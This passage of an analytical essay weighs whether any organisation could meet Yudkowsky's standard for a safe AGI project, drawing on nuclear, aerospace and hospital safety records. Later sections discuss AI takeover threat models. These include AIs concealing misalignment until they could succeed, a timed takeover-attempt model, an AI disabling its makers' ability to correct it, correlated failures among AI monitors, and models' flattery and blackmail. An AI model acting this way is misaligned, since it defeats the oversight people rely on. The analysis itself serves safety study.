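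Its record on secrecy is worse. The wartime project that built the atomic bomb had guards, fences and background checks, but Soviet spies still got the design out. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. That lead was twice what Yudkowsky asks for, despite the project's failure at research closure.

The command systems for these weapons have also survived false alarms. Leveson counts a few in fifty years and says none led to a loss, mostly because the designers were so conservative. She wants future designers to keep software to a minimum and to keep AI out of these systems altogether, because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy. An AGI project cannot follow that advice. The organizations with the best records could often choose a simpler machine, but a company trying to build the most capable AI in the world has given up much of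 that option.

### Two ways to read a clean record

Safety researchers have argued for decades about what such records mean. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually produce catastrophic accidents no matter who runs them. These technologies are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Organizations struggle to manage both at once, because complexity requires letting people on the spot improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Perrow thought society should abandon the worst of these technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

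A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. All three seemed to run a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest, and such organizations became known as high-reliability organizations. On the carriers, authority could shift in an emergency from the highest-ranking officer to whoever knew most about the problem, which is one answer to Perrow's dilemma.

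The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and came out closer to Perrow's. This looked like a hard case for Perrow, since there had been no accidental detonation. But Sagan found more near misses than a theory of high reliability would lead one to expect, and the organizations involved often explained them away instead of learning from them.

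One of his cases was a B-52 that crashed in January 1968 near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. If one of the bombs had detonated, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber. To commanders in the United States, that would have looked much like a Soviet attack, so the extra safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake.

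In 1994 the two camps argued over Sagan's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organizations work and had never proposed the general theory Sagan was testing.

Both views are easy to defend against almost any record. If a complex system runs for thirty years without a catastrophe, a follower of Perrow can say the accident hasn't happened yet. If it then has one, a proponent of high reliability theory can say the organization must not have been managing it properly. The critic of AI doom likewise complains that Yudkowsky's view is hard to refute, and in this debate the complaint applies to optimists as well as pessimists.

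Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, later criticized Perrow's theory because nobody had provided criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Without such criteria, people can decide how tightly coupled a system was after looking at its accident record. Hopkins also argued that the theory fits few real accidents. He thought it did not fit even Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because ordinary management failures could explain that accident.

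High-reliability researchers also have a measurement problem, because they put a lot of weight on an organization's culture. *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, quotes La Porte, one of these researchers, calling organizational culture a "slippery concept" whose use is open to stiff criticism.

Sagan's method partly answers the charge of untestability. Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree about what happens inside an organization between disasters, such as whether it reports its near misses and whether extra safeguards make it safer. Researchers can check those things without waiting for a catastrophe. The same approach could work for AI companies, which have already had a fair number of near misses.

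The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both theories. It thought the high-reliability research described the culture that NASA should have, and it warned that believing that accidents are inevitable could lead managers to accept risks they could have prevented. It learned from Perrow that extra layers of protection add complexity and can themselves cause failures. It also conceded that no organization handling high-risk technology can avoid accidents indefinitely.

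That concession matters more for AGI than for spaceflight. If Yudkowsky is right that one failure could kill everyone, a project has to avoid even the first accident, not just make accidents rare. Perrow thought no amount of good management could ensure this in a sufficiently complex and tightly coupled system. His view differs slightly from premise 2, because he located the trouble in the technology. His remedy was to build something else or nothing at all, and he would have seen little value in a list of six things that a good project should do.

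### From aircraft carriers to AI companies

Raymond Arnold, the "Raemon" who recommended Yudkowsky's essay to the forum's readers, spent about ten hours in 2022 looking for lessons in this research and published rough notes called *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*. He had started before the essay appeared, and he wanted to know what an AI company needs in order to work safely on dangerous technology. He thought Yudkowsky had a higher bar in mind, a company that a researcher could feel actively good about joining.

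Some of the advice seemed to carry over easily, such as tracking small failures and auditing what the organization actually does. But Arnold doubted that the main examples were very relevant. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews do roughly the same thing over and over, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident quickly. AI researchers try new things and may not discover their mistakes for a long time.

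High-reliability organizations let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, a sensible rule that can go wrong in an AI company. Arnold pointed out that the person who knows most about designing the system might have no security mindset. Deferring to expertise would then put the wrong person in charge. The Navy reduces this risk by having different people build and certify a submarine, but that works because both groups know what a sound pipe joint looks like.

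He also found a report from a group of hospitals that had tried to copy the nuclear carriers. According to the report, the group's rate of serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. Arnold was rightly suspicious of so perfect a result. The rate counted departures from the normal standard of care that caused more than minor temporary harm. It depended on staff reporting them, so a hospital could lower its rate by reporting fewer events as well as by treating patients better.

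In a later post he still used the hospitals' graph as a hint about the minimum time an organization might need to change its culture. Even if the hospitals exaggerated their success, they reported that it took most of a decade, in a field where the harm is easy to see and nobody wants to kill a patient. An AI company that expects to build AGI within a few years and does not already work this way would have to change much faster.

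Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft was a closer match for AI research than the daily running of a carrier, because new planes "consistently seem to mostly work", but he did not know where to look for the evidence. The evidence from new rockets is less encouraging. Benjamin and colleagues looked at nineteen launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% over the systems' whole histories, even though rocket engineers are skilled and careful and know that everyone will see their failures.

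Naval Reactors supports the opposite conclusion, so one could defend either view by choosing the example. The outcomes probably differed because Rickover's team could test more beforehand. They could run a complete reactor plant on land for as long as they liked, whereas a rocket's builders can't see all of its parts working together at full speed and in the right environment until it flies. It therefore matters whether AGI is more like the reactor or the rocket, and we can't learn that from the history of organizations.

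### Security and lead time in late 2026

AI developers have become much richer since Yudkowsky wrote his list, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still do not meet the letter of his security standard. Both sell access to their models over the internet and rely on other companies' data centers, while an adequate project would keep its code in its own guarded room with no outside connection. A company might not need a sealed room until it runs an AGI, which is different from selling today's models. But it would then have to change how it works when it was busiest, and the hospitals' experience suggests that this would be slow. A sealed room would also do little for research closure, because an employee who remembers a discovery from a meeting can take it to a competitor.

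The leading companies are even further from adequacy in lead time. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best models on sale, and anyone can download and run them without their makers' permission. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Kimi models.

The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than the public one. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to one another. To have two years to spare, one of them would need to be hiding a very large advance from its competitors as well as from the public. Nobody has publicly shown a lead of even one year.

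### One condition at a time

Most of the six conditions have some precedent individually. The United States led the Soviet Union by four years with the atomic bomb and by more than three with the nuclear submarine, so a two-year lead in an important technology is plausible. The Navy's safety authorities can keep a submarine in port even if its program manager objects. Guards, security clearances and computers with no outside connection are ordinary in military work, and Leveson lists this kind of isolation among the few highly successful security measures.

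Research closure has a weaker record. The wartime bomb project took secrecy more seriously than any AI company does, and spies still stole the bomb's design. Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade makes an exception for special operations by major governments, but these spies worked quietly from inside the project, which the grade is supposed to rule out.

None of these organizations was committed to the common good in his sense. The Navy builds warships for one country, and controls on nuclear weapons exist partly to ensure that the weapons work when a president wants to use them. Many charities and public health agencies aim to benefit everyone, but they have not usually had a dangerous technology that rivals wanted to steal.

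Only an AI project could meet the alignment-mindset condition as written, because it requires a technical lead who has already invented deep new alignment measures. The closest equivalent is probably how people at Naval Reactors think about reactors. Their example suggests that an organization can be full of people who look for hidden weaknesses and stay that way for decades after its founder leaves.

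No organization in these histories combined all six, and AI companies do not combine them now. Premise 2 therefore still stands as worded, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a new task often requires a combination of abilities that nobody has needed before. Before the 1960s, no organization had met the conditions for landing people on the Moon, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that none could.

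The Moon landing also shows a limit of the optimistic comparison, because NASA was able to learn from a fatal accident. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test. NASA stopped, redesigned the capsule, and reached the Moon two and a half years later. Naval Reactors is the best evidence that people can sometimes succeed without such a lesson, but its engineers had a working prototype on land.

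## How the standard is derived from the difficulty of the problem

Yudkowsky and people who agree with him defend his standard the way Bensinger defended his view of society. They say that the problem determines how high the standard is, and that he is only reporting it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence to "various basic features of the problem" in *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the website for their 2025 book.

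In the "Further Remarks" at the end of his essay on the six dimensions, Yudkowsky explains the assumptions behind his grades. They don't let him calculate a standard as exactly as a rocket engineer can calculate how powerful a rocket must be to reach the Moon, but anyone who wants a lower standard can say which assumption is wrong. That is more useful than pointing out that nobody has met the current one.

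### The dangerous year

Yudkowsky imagines a project that has built an AGI but can't yet use it safely. The team has given up some of the system's ability to make it easier to inspect, and has surrounded it with safeguards. They are trying to align it well enough to do one limited job, which is to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. He assumes that some project has to do this. He expected this stage to last at least a year.

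During that year the code is already dangerous, because removing safeguards is much quicker than designing them. Someone who removed them and ran the system at full power could destroy the world immediately, and if the code became public, somebody would do it. Yudkowsky thought the result would probably be the same if only a few governments' spies got the code, since each government would fear the others and at least one would get the alignment question wrong. So the project has to keep major governments from stealing the code throughout that year.

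The project has to guard its ideas as well as its code. Yudkowsky argued for research closure because he expected that a careless group with the project's key insights could build an AGI that nobody could align, using about a tenth of the labor and less time.

This stage is also why a project needs a lead. In a later passage that Bensinger quoted beneath the essay, Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that they could decide not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Suppose a careful project needs one year of safety work. It has a year to spare if its rivals are two years behind, but if they are only six months behind, they can build an unsafe AGI six months before the safe one is ready.

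But this reasoning does not establish two years as the required lead. MIRI's 2017 strategy document, also quoted there, warned that making most kinds of AGI safe after the fact would mean "long, multi-year delays". A two-year lead would be too short for a project that needed three years for repairs and far longer than necessary for one that needed two months.

A board that controls the code can do anything a thief could do, so the people in command must understand the danger for the same reason the project needs guards. Commitment to the common good matters most if the project succeeds. Yudkowsky expected the first safe AGI to be too limited to defend the world against an unrestrained superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop anyone from creating one. That would give them a veto over every later use of AGI, and nobody could overrule them if they used it badly.

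Alignment mindset is for catching flaws that will not show up in any test people can survive. Somebody has to notice such a flaw in advance, because the project can't learn about it from an accident.

Each condition depends mainly on one assumption, and a project could get by with much less if that assumption were false:

| Condition | Main assumption behind it | What might be enough without it |
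|---|---|---|
| Operational security | For a year or more, anyone with the code could cause a catastrophe by removing safeguards | Ordinary protection against commercial theft |
| Research closure | Leaked ideas would let careless rivals build AGI sooner | Ordinary trade secrecy |
| Resources | Safety work takes a year or more, and rivals will not wait | Enough money to do the work, with no lead |
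| Trustworthy command | One bad decision by the people in charge could be irreversible | An ordinary company board, with regulators to correct it |
| Commitment to the common good | The first project to succeed will control how everyone else uses AGI | Leaders who obey the law |
| Alignment mindset | No test that people can survive will reveal the fatal flaw | Competent engineers who test the system and fix what goes wrong |

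An optimistic assumption can loosen some requirements and tighten others. If alignment turned out to be easy, a project would need less lead time and less alignment mindset. But if an AGI reliably did what its owners wanted, it would matter more who owned it, and a thief could give a stolen copy his own orders. Someone who is optimistic about alignment may still want strict security and very good leaders.

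Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, preferred openness. He hoped researchers would work out how to give an AI humanity's values before anyone built AGI, and then tell everybody, so that whoever built it first would know how to do this. Bensinger agreed that, other things being equal, knowledge about alignment should spread widely. But he thought it overwhelmingly likely that AGI would come before a full solution, so the world would need protection in the meantime. A project could publish what it learns about safety and keep quiet about how to make AI more powerful, although some discoveries would help with both.

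### How engineers prepare for a single try

The case for alignment mindset depends on a claim about what testing can reveal. Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* draws on ordinary engineering to support that claim. Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not do that work himself and does not call himself an expert, but he saw how his colleagues did it.

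He was partly answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the "wholesale rejection" of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. Achiam wanted AI researchers to write hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error rates for each kind of use.

Byrnes's colleagues first established exactly what a device had to do, such as report a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a set amount of noise, and what conditions it would face, including heat, vibration and attempted sabotage. Then they built mathematical models that predicted the whole device's performance from the properties of its parts, allowing for the chance that some parts would fail. Finally, they shook, spun, froze and irradiated the device, and compared the measurements with the predictions.

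How a test result compares with the prediction can matter more than whether the device passes. Suppose a model predicts that a bracket will bend two millimeters under a load, the safe limit is ten, and the bracket bends four. The bracket passes easily, but the engineers now know that they don't understand it, so they can't trust the model's predictions about conditions they can't reproduce. The shuttle's eroded O-rings gave NASA's managers that kind of warning.

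The Parker team could not test their probe in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, and it worked the first time. Byrnes therefore thinks a first try can succeed, but he worries that nobody knows how to prepare for the first try with AI.

He considers an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not invented it yet. An AGI would be valuable because it too could do profitable things that nobody had thought of. Listing what it must not do would not solve the problem, because an AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and for one that obeys the spirit, a single line reading "Don't do bad things" should work as well as 300 pages.

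Byrnes nevertheless calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for making the task very difficult instead of hopeless. He says "I don't know!" about how to apply them to AGI, but guesses that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives or character more than its actions.

If Byrnes is right, even the best-run organization in the world couldn't meet the minimum today, because the necessary science doesn't exist. He adds that AI companies also lack the ability, the culture, the time and, for the most part, the desire to do such rigorous work, and he cites Yudkowsky's essay on this point. His argument doesn't support secrecy, because a team could follow every practice on his list in public if no rival were racing to build AGI.

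People do open-ended work without specifications all the time. Nobody had a specification for Bezos, for example, but he was one man with familiar human motives, and courts and competitors could restrain him. Byrnes is thinking of millions of AGIs, each as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and far faster, that go on learning for what would feel to them like centuries.

In the comments, one reader suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car that works on a warm, dry, indoor track at less than ten kilometers an hour. That car might fail completely at high speed in cold rain. This is an example of distribution shift, in which people use a system under different conditions from those they tested it in.

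Another reader hoped to make a reliable system from unreliable parts by having many aligned AIs watch the few that weren't. If three watchers each miss one dangerous act in a thousand and fail independently, all three will miss the same act only once in a billion. But three copies of the same model may overlook the same thing for the same reason, which would keep the rate close to one in a thousand. The hidden keys in MIRI's password example had the same weakness.

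### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares put distribution shift at the center of their 2025 book. They argue that an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, but that past a certain point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the first critical try, when an AI crosses that point, and the methods have to work afterward.

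Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) links "first critical try" to the first time AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. AIs could have that power and never use it, so this definition does not assume that a catastrophe will happen.

An AI has different options on the two sides of the gap, and a test can't easily hide the difference from it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in a part of the book's online supplement, which a reader reproduced beneath Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They imagine deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. They could test him first as the mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behavior there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

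Researchers might try to learn what an AI would do with a real chance to take over by fooling it into believing it has one, or by reading its internal states. Yudkowsky and Soares think both methods are possible in principle. But both require a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it will change as the AI becomes a superintelligence, and nobody could fully check that theory before relying on it.

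Being able to correct mistakes later does not remove the problem, because a mistake may disable the means of correction. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. A misaligned AI might cut off its makers' means of correction on purpose.

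Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies holding the second claim. He accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs but doubts that they will learn enough.

Having only one try does not by itself make success unlikely. His essay also discusses the fall of France in 1940, when the Germans bypassed the country's border fortifications by going through the Ardennes forest. A commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Carlsmith similarly argues that people do get complex things right the first time if they can practice in low-stakes conditions similar enough to the real ones. So the pessimists also need to show that conditions after the gap will be very different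 from those before it.

There may also be more than one critical try, if people keep building stronger systems. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worked out how quickly the risk would have to fall. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 for the first launch, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* launches is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1),

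which shrinks toward zero even though each launch is safer than the last. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving them all never falls below one half. MIRI's plan avoided an endless series by having the first safe AGI bring the dangerous period to an end.

### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between before and after. They argue that most technologies develop gradually, and that many levels of power lie between a helpless AI and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. If AIs spend a long time at such levels, people can watch for problems and correct them. They say language models became more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, noticed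 faults and patched them.

They give the example of genetically engineering people to be smarter. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. But nobody would say that society had only one try at making genetic engineering safe, because it could observe each generation and adjust the next.

This example is persuasive partly because each generation would resemble the one before. Parents and their enhanced children would share most of their genes and much of their upbringing, so the parents' behavior would be a good guide to the children's. When a reader raised a similar case beneath Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one reply was that it was significantly easier than AI but could still go irretrievably wrong. The example shows that small steps help when each is a good guide to the next, and the two sides dispute whether this is true of AI. Barnett and colleagues expect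 a resemblance because, they argue, the bad behavior of existing models, such as flattery and blackmail, is recognizably human.

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also rejects the sharp line. In his version of the story about Bob, many generations of Bobs start as interns and become managers, then perhaps mayors, and govern a province before anyone gives them a country. For the plan to fail without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects to see increasingly large failures long before one that kills everyone, though he thinks humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

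Yudkowsky replied to Barak that crossing the gap smoothly doesn't remove the need to generalize across it. He makes the same point about France in his 2026 essay. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defenses before the next arrived.

Byrnes thinks his argument holds whether progress is gradual or sudden. He compares AGI to a nuclear weapon that might set the atmosphere on fire. People could first explode a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two-tenths as powerful, and so on. Each time the atmosphere didn't burn, they would learn that a bomb of that size was safe, but not whether the next one would be. Small steps would not help them, because they could not recover from the first failure.

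The physicists who built the first atomic bomb did worry about this. They relied on a calculation showing that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Small tests are much more useful to people with such a theory, because the tests can check the numbers that go into it. Byrnes wants AI researchers to have that kind of understanding. But his analogy assumes that no minor fires will come first, and Barak expects many of them.

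Byrnes's argument is harder to answer than one that depends on a sudden jump. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth expect AI's abilities to jump sharply once it reaches AGI. Evidence of steady progress would count against that forecast, but it would not show that an AI that cannot take over will behave the same way once it can.

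Gradual progress does not answer the argument about leaks either. The longer a project's AGI takes to go from dangerous in the wrong hands to safe in the right ones, the longer the project has to guard it. But Barak points out that slow progress would help people outside the project defend themselves, because they would have strong AIs of their own.

### How much carries over

Yudkowsky and Barak both accept that AIs may one day be able to kill everyone, and that people can learn something from weaker AIs. They disagree about how much of what people learn will still be true of an AI that could take over. A commenter on Barak's review observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The conditions are different, but not in ways that affect the machine. Yudkowsky thinks the change to superintelligence will be far larger than a space probe's move from the laboratory into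 space, and that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood space.

Lawfare's reviewer says the book does not conclusively settle three questions, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The answer could greatly change the odds of an AI takeover. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thought that three years of work with near-human AGIs would make a takeover look about a third as likely. That would lower a 90% estimate to 30%, which is a big improvement but still a terrible risk.

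The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on whether misaligned AIs reveal their misalignment early. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's review showed how steady progress could produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. It seems harmless for 22 days, then tries to take over on the next. If its makers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18 instead. They would then have a real attempt to study, but that attempt would have an 18% chance of succeeding.

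Barak objected that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. With many copies from several companies, some would probably act too soon and get caught. A commenter named Ryan described a case in which that would not help much. If AIs could reliably hide their intentions above a certain level of ability, but couldn't take over until they reached a much higher level, researchers could study only the AIs too weak to hide their intentions. Their methods would then have to keep working on all the more capable AIs, up to those strong enough to take over.

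If Barak is right, misaligned AIs will keep getting caught until shortly before they could succeed. Engineers could then work on failures they had seen, though they would have to fix the causes and not just train the AIs to stop showing symptoms. In the case Ryan describes, the AIs stop getting caught much earlier, so a project needs someone who can find the flaw without ever having seen it do harm.

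## Whether meeting part of the standard helps

A company that can't get two years ahead of its rivals can still screen its staff, keep its best ideas to itself and write down the assumptions behind its safety work. But under the first premise of the argument for doom, a project that meets four of the six conditions ends in the same catastrophe as one that meets none.

Yudkowsky thinks partial measures improve a project's odds, but that a project in a bad enough position gains almost nothing from the improvement. He explains why in MIRI's dialogue about trading drones.

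### The logistic success curve

Mr. Topaz heads the drone company. When Amber worries that somebody could fool the drones into giving away money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Coral has never met him, but she concludes that he lacks even ordinary paranoia. Amber begs her to advise him anyway, arguing that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

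Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of a project like this one rather than adding ten percentage points to its chance of success. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Very tactful advice might make him five times as likely to succeed, which would bring the odds to 200,000 to 1 and his chance "from 0.0% to 0.0%". If the project had started at 15%, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

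If *p* is the chance of success, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*). An improvement that multiplies the odds by *k* raises the chance to

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

With *k* = 5, the same improvement has very different effects on different projects:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
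| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 4.0 |

The logarithm of the odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rises by the same amount each time the odds grow fivefold. Plotting the chance of success, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), against *x* gives the logistic success curve, an S-shaped line that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends this scale for cases where a small difference between two probabilities matters more than its size suggests. Survival is such a case, because although Coral's advice would raise Topaz's chance of success by only four in a million, that increase would save 32,000 lives on average if eight billion were at stake.

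The curve also makes early improvements look less useful than they are. Suppose Topaz's company could make nine improvements, each as good as Coral's. After six, its chance would still be only about 1.5%. The seventh would raise it to 7%, the eighth to 28% and the ninth to 66%. The last three produce nearly all the visible gain, but they would achieve very little without the first six. So a small first step can be worth taking if more are likely to follow. Coral would probably answer that Topaz will never make the other eight improvements, because he would have to want each one.

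Coral's million to one is only an illustration. The curve describes what happens at each point, but somebody still has to work out where a real project is on it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes Yudkowsky's later description of Earth's prospects as deep in "the basement of the logistic success curve".

### Not knowing where you are on it

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in Topaz's position and a 20% chance that it is at the 15% point. Its overall chance of success is about 3%. If it multiplies its odds by five, it gains almost nothing in Topaz's position but 31.9 percentage points at the 15% point, for an average gain of 0.2 × 31.9, or about 6.4 points. This more than triples its overall chance of success, though it still thinks it will probably fail.

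The average gain would fall below a tenth of a point only if the company were more than 99.7% sure that it was at the bottom. People who call partial measures worthless therefore need to be almost certain that they are at the bottom, not just pessimistic. Few real measures would multiply anyone's odds by five, but one that multiplied them by 1.5 would still gain this company about 1.2 points.

Amber makes a suggestion that sounds similar. She can hardly win if everything Coral says is true, so perhaps she should assume that it is all false. Coral rightly calls it "sheer madness" to do this more than once, because the unlikely assumptions soon multiply. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of existing. The company in the example makes no such assumption. It still believes that it is probably at the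 bottom, and it chooses the measure because of what it would gain if that belief is wrong.

Uncertainty has the same effect even if the standard really is a cliff, with certain failure on one side and certain success on the other. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems that nobody solves until they have spent some amount of effort, and that they solve completely once they have. If people don't know that amount even to within a factor of ten, their chance of success rises gradually as they spend more. A simple version of the model treats every doubling between the lowest plausible amount, *x*, and the highest, *y*, as equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. The chance of success from spending *z* is then

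ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose making AGI safe could take anywhere from one to a thousand units of effort, and the amount required is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. Then each doubling of effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is from two units to four or from 200 to 400. A company that would never reach a thousand units still has a good reason to go from ten to twenty.

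The model assumes that the problem is solvable, so anyone who doubts this should multiply the result by the chance that it is. The model also fails if part of the task is known to require a large amount of work. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work before it can succeed at all, going from ten units to twenty doesn't improve its chances. This is close to how Yudkowsky sees his standard. He believes he can see particular obstacles that a lesser project has no way around, so he doesn't think of "adequate" as a guess from the middle of a wide range. Whether meeting part of the standard helps therefore depends in part on how accurately he has identified those obstacles.

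### Six conditions at once

Yudkowsky's standard looks especially hopeless when someone multiplies the probabilities of meeting its conditions. If a project needs all six and has an independent 50% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting them all is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. When every condition is essential, meeting one adds little until the rest are in place. Making one of the six certain would only double the chance to 3.1%, but if the other five were already certain, it would raise the chance from 50% to 100%.

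Yudkowsky himself warned against this kind of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He explained that a forecaster should estimate the chance of passing each stage by assuming that the earlier ones have already been passed. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had a 2% chance of winning it. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, so he is more likely to pass the fifth.

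The same is true of companies. A company with a board that understands alignment and a technical lead with real power probably also takes security seriously. Suppose half of all companies are well run and meet each condition 90% of the time, while the other half meet each only 10% of the time. A company picked at random still has a 50% chance of meeting any given condition, but its chance of meeting all six is about 27%, compared with 1.6% if the conditions were independent.

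Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Yudkowsky feared that military-grade security and trustworthy command would conflict in this way. A project could then have a good chance of achieving either one but no chance of both.

Yudkowsky also warned that people list stages without considering other ways to reach the goal. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, he said, so a skeptic can make anything look unlikely by adding more stages. A skeptic could split his six conditions into twelve, give each a 50% chance, and get 0.02%. But breaking a forecast into steps isn't always a mistake. A commenter on his post recalled that the best forecasters in one large forecasting project did this all the time. And Yudkowsky reached his own verdict by looking at actual projects, not by multiplying probabilities.

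The result changes even more if one condition can make up for another. With independent 50% chances, the number of conditions a project really needs makes a huge difference:

| Conditions needed | Chance of meeting them |
|---|---|
| All six | 1.6% |
| Any five | 10.9% |
| Any four | 34.4% |
| Any three | 65.6% |

Strength in one part of the standard could plausibly sometimes make up for weakness in another. The wartime bomb project's four-year lead compensated for its poor secrecy. A large lead might also give an AI company time to find mistakes that a better technical leader would have caught at once. But extra guards can't repair a flawed alignment plan, and Yudkowsky thinks time alone won't help people who can't see the flaw.

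Partial measures can also do harm if they slow a company down. Coral expects a secure system to take at least 50% longer or two years longer to build than a careless one, whichever is less. If a company uses up a six-month lead over its rivals on defenses that a foreign government can still get through, it loses the lead and may gain very little. Screening staff or writing down assumptions takes much less time, so a company that can't meet the whole standard should probably start there.

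The multiplication problem affects optimistic plans too. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and says there are more. For example, AI has to improve without large, unexpected jumps, tests have to reveal dangerous abilities, and Google has to devote enough of its computing power to alignment when other uses would be more profitable. If each of the eight conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working.

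The essay's remedy is to write plans whose parts don't all depend on the same conditions. One measure might need condition A, another B but not A, and a third only C. Google's plan does a little of this by trying both to train a model not to pursue bad goals and to limit the damage if the training fails. A project with safeguards like these can survive when one of them fails, whereas missing any one of Yudkowsky's conditions is enough to make it fail.

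### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, denies that the world is at the bottom of the curve. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he writes that people need a plan when they will fail by default and have to achieve several unlikely things to succeed, as when they start a company. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, so he instead offers a playbook, a set of actions that could each improve the odds.

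Karnofsky imagines a future with "minimal dignity", in which the groups working on AI takeover hardly grow after 2023 and nobody in them has a surprising insight. Even then, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10%. This would take two pieces of luck. First, AIs of roughly human ability might prove easy to align, perhaps because they learn ordinary human concepts from human writing and need only a little further training to act on them. Second, aligned AIs could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help find an inexpensive alignment method, patch insecure software or show governments that the danger is real.

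He also argues that most successful ventures, including the organizations he helped to build, look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He gives the eradication of smallpox as an example of people defeating a global threat. He expects the response to AI to be just as messy, with safety rules that companies can game and reckless people at even the best laboratories. But flawed safety measures may still prevent a disaster, just as a person who sleeps under a bed net with large holes may still avoid malaria.

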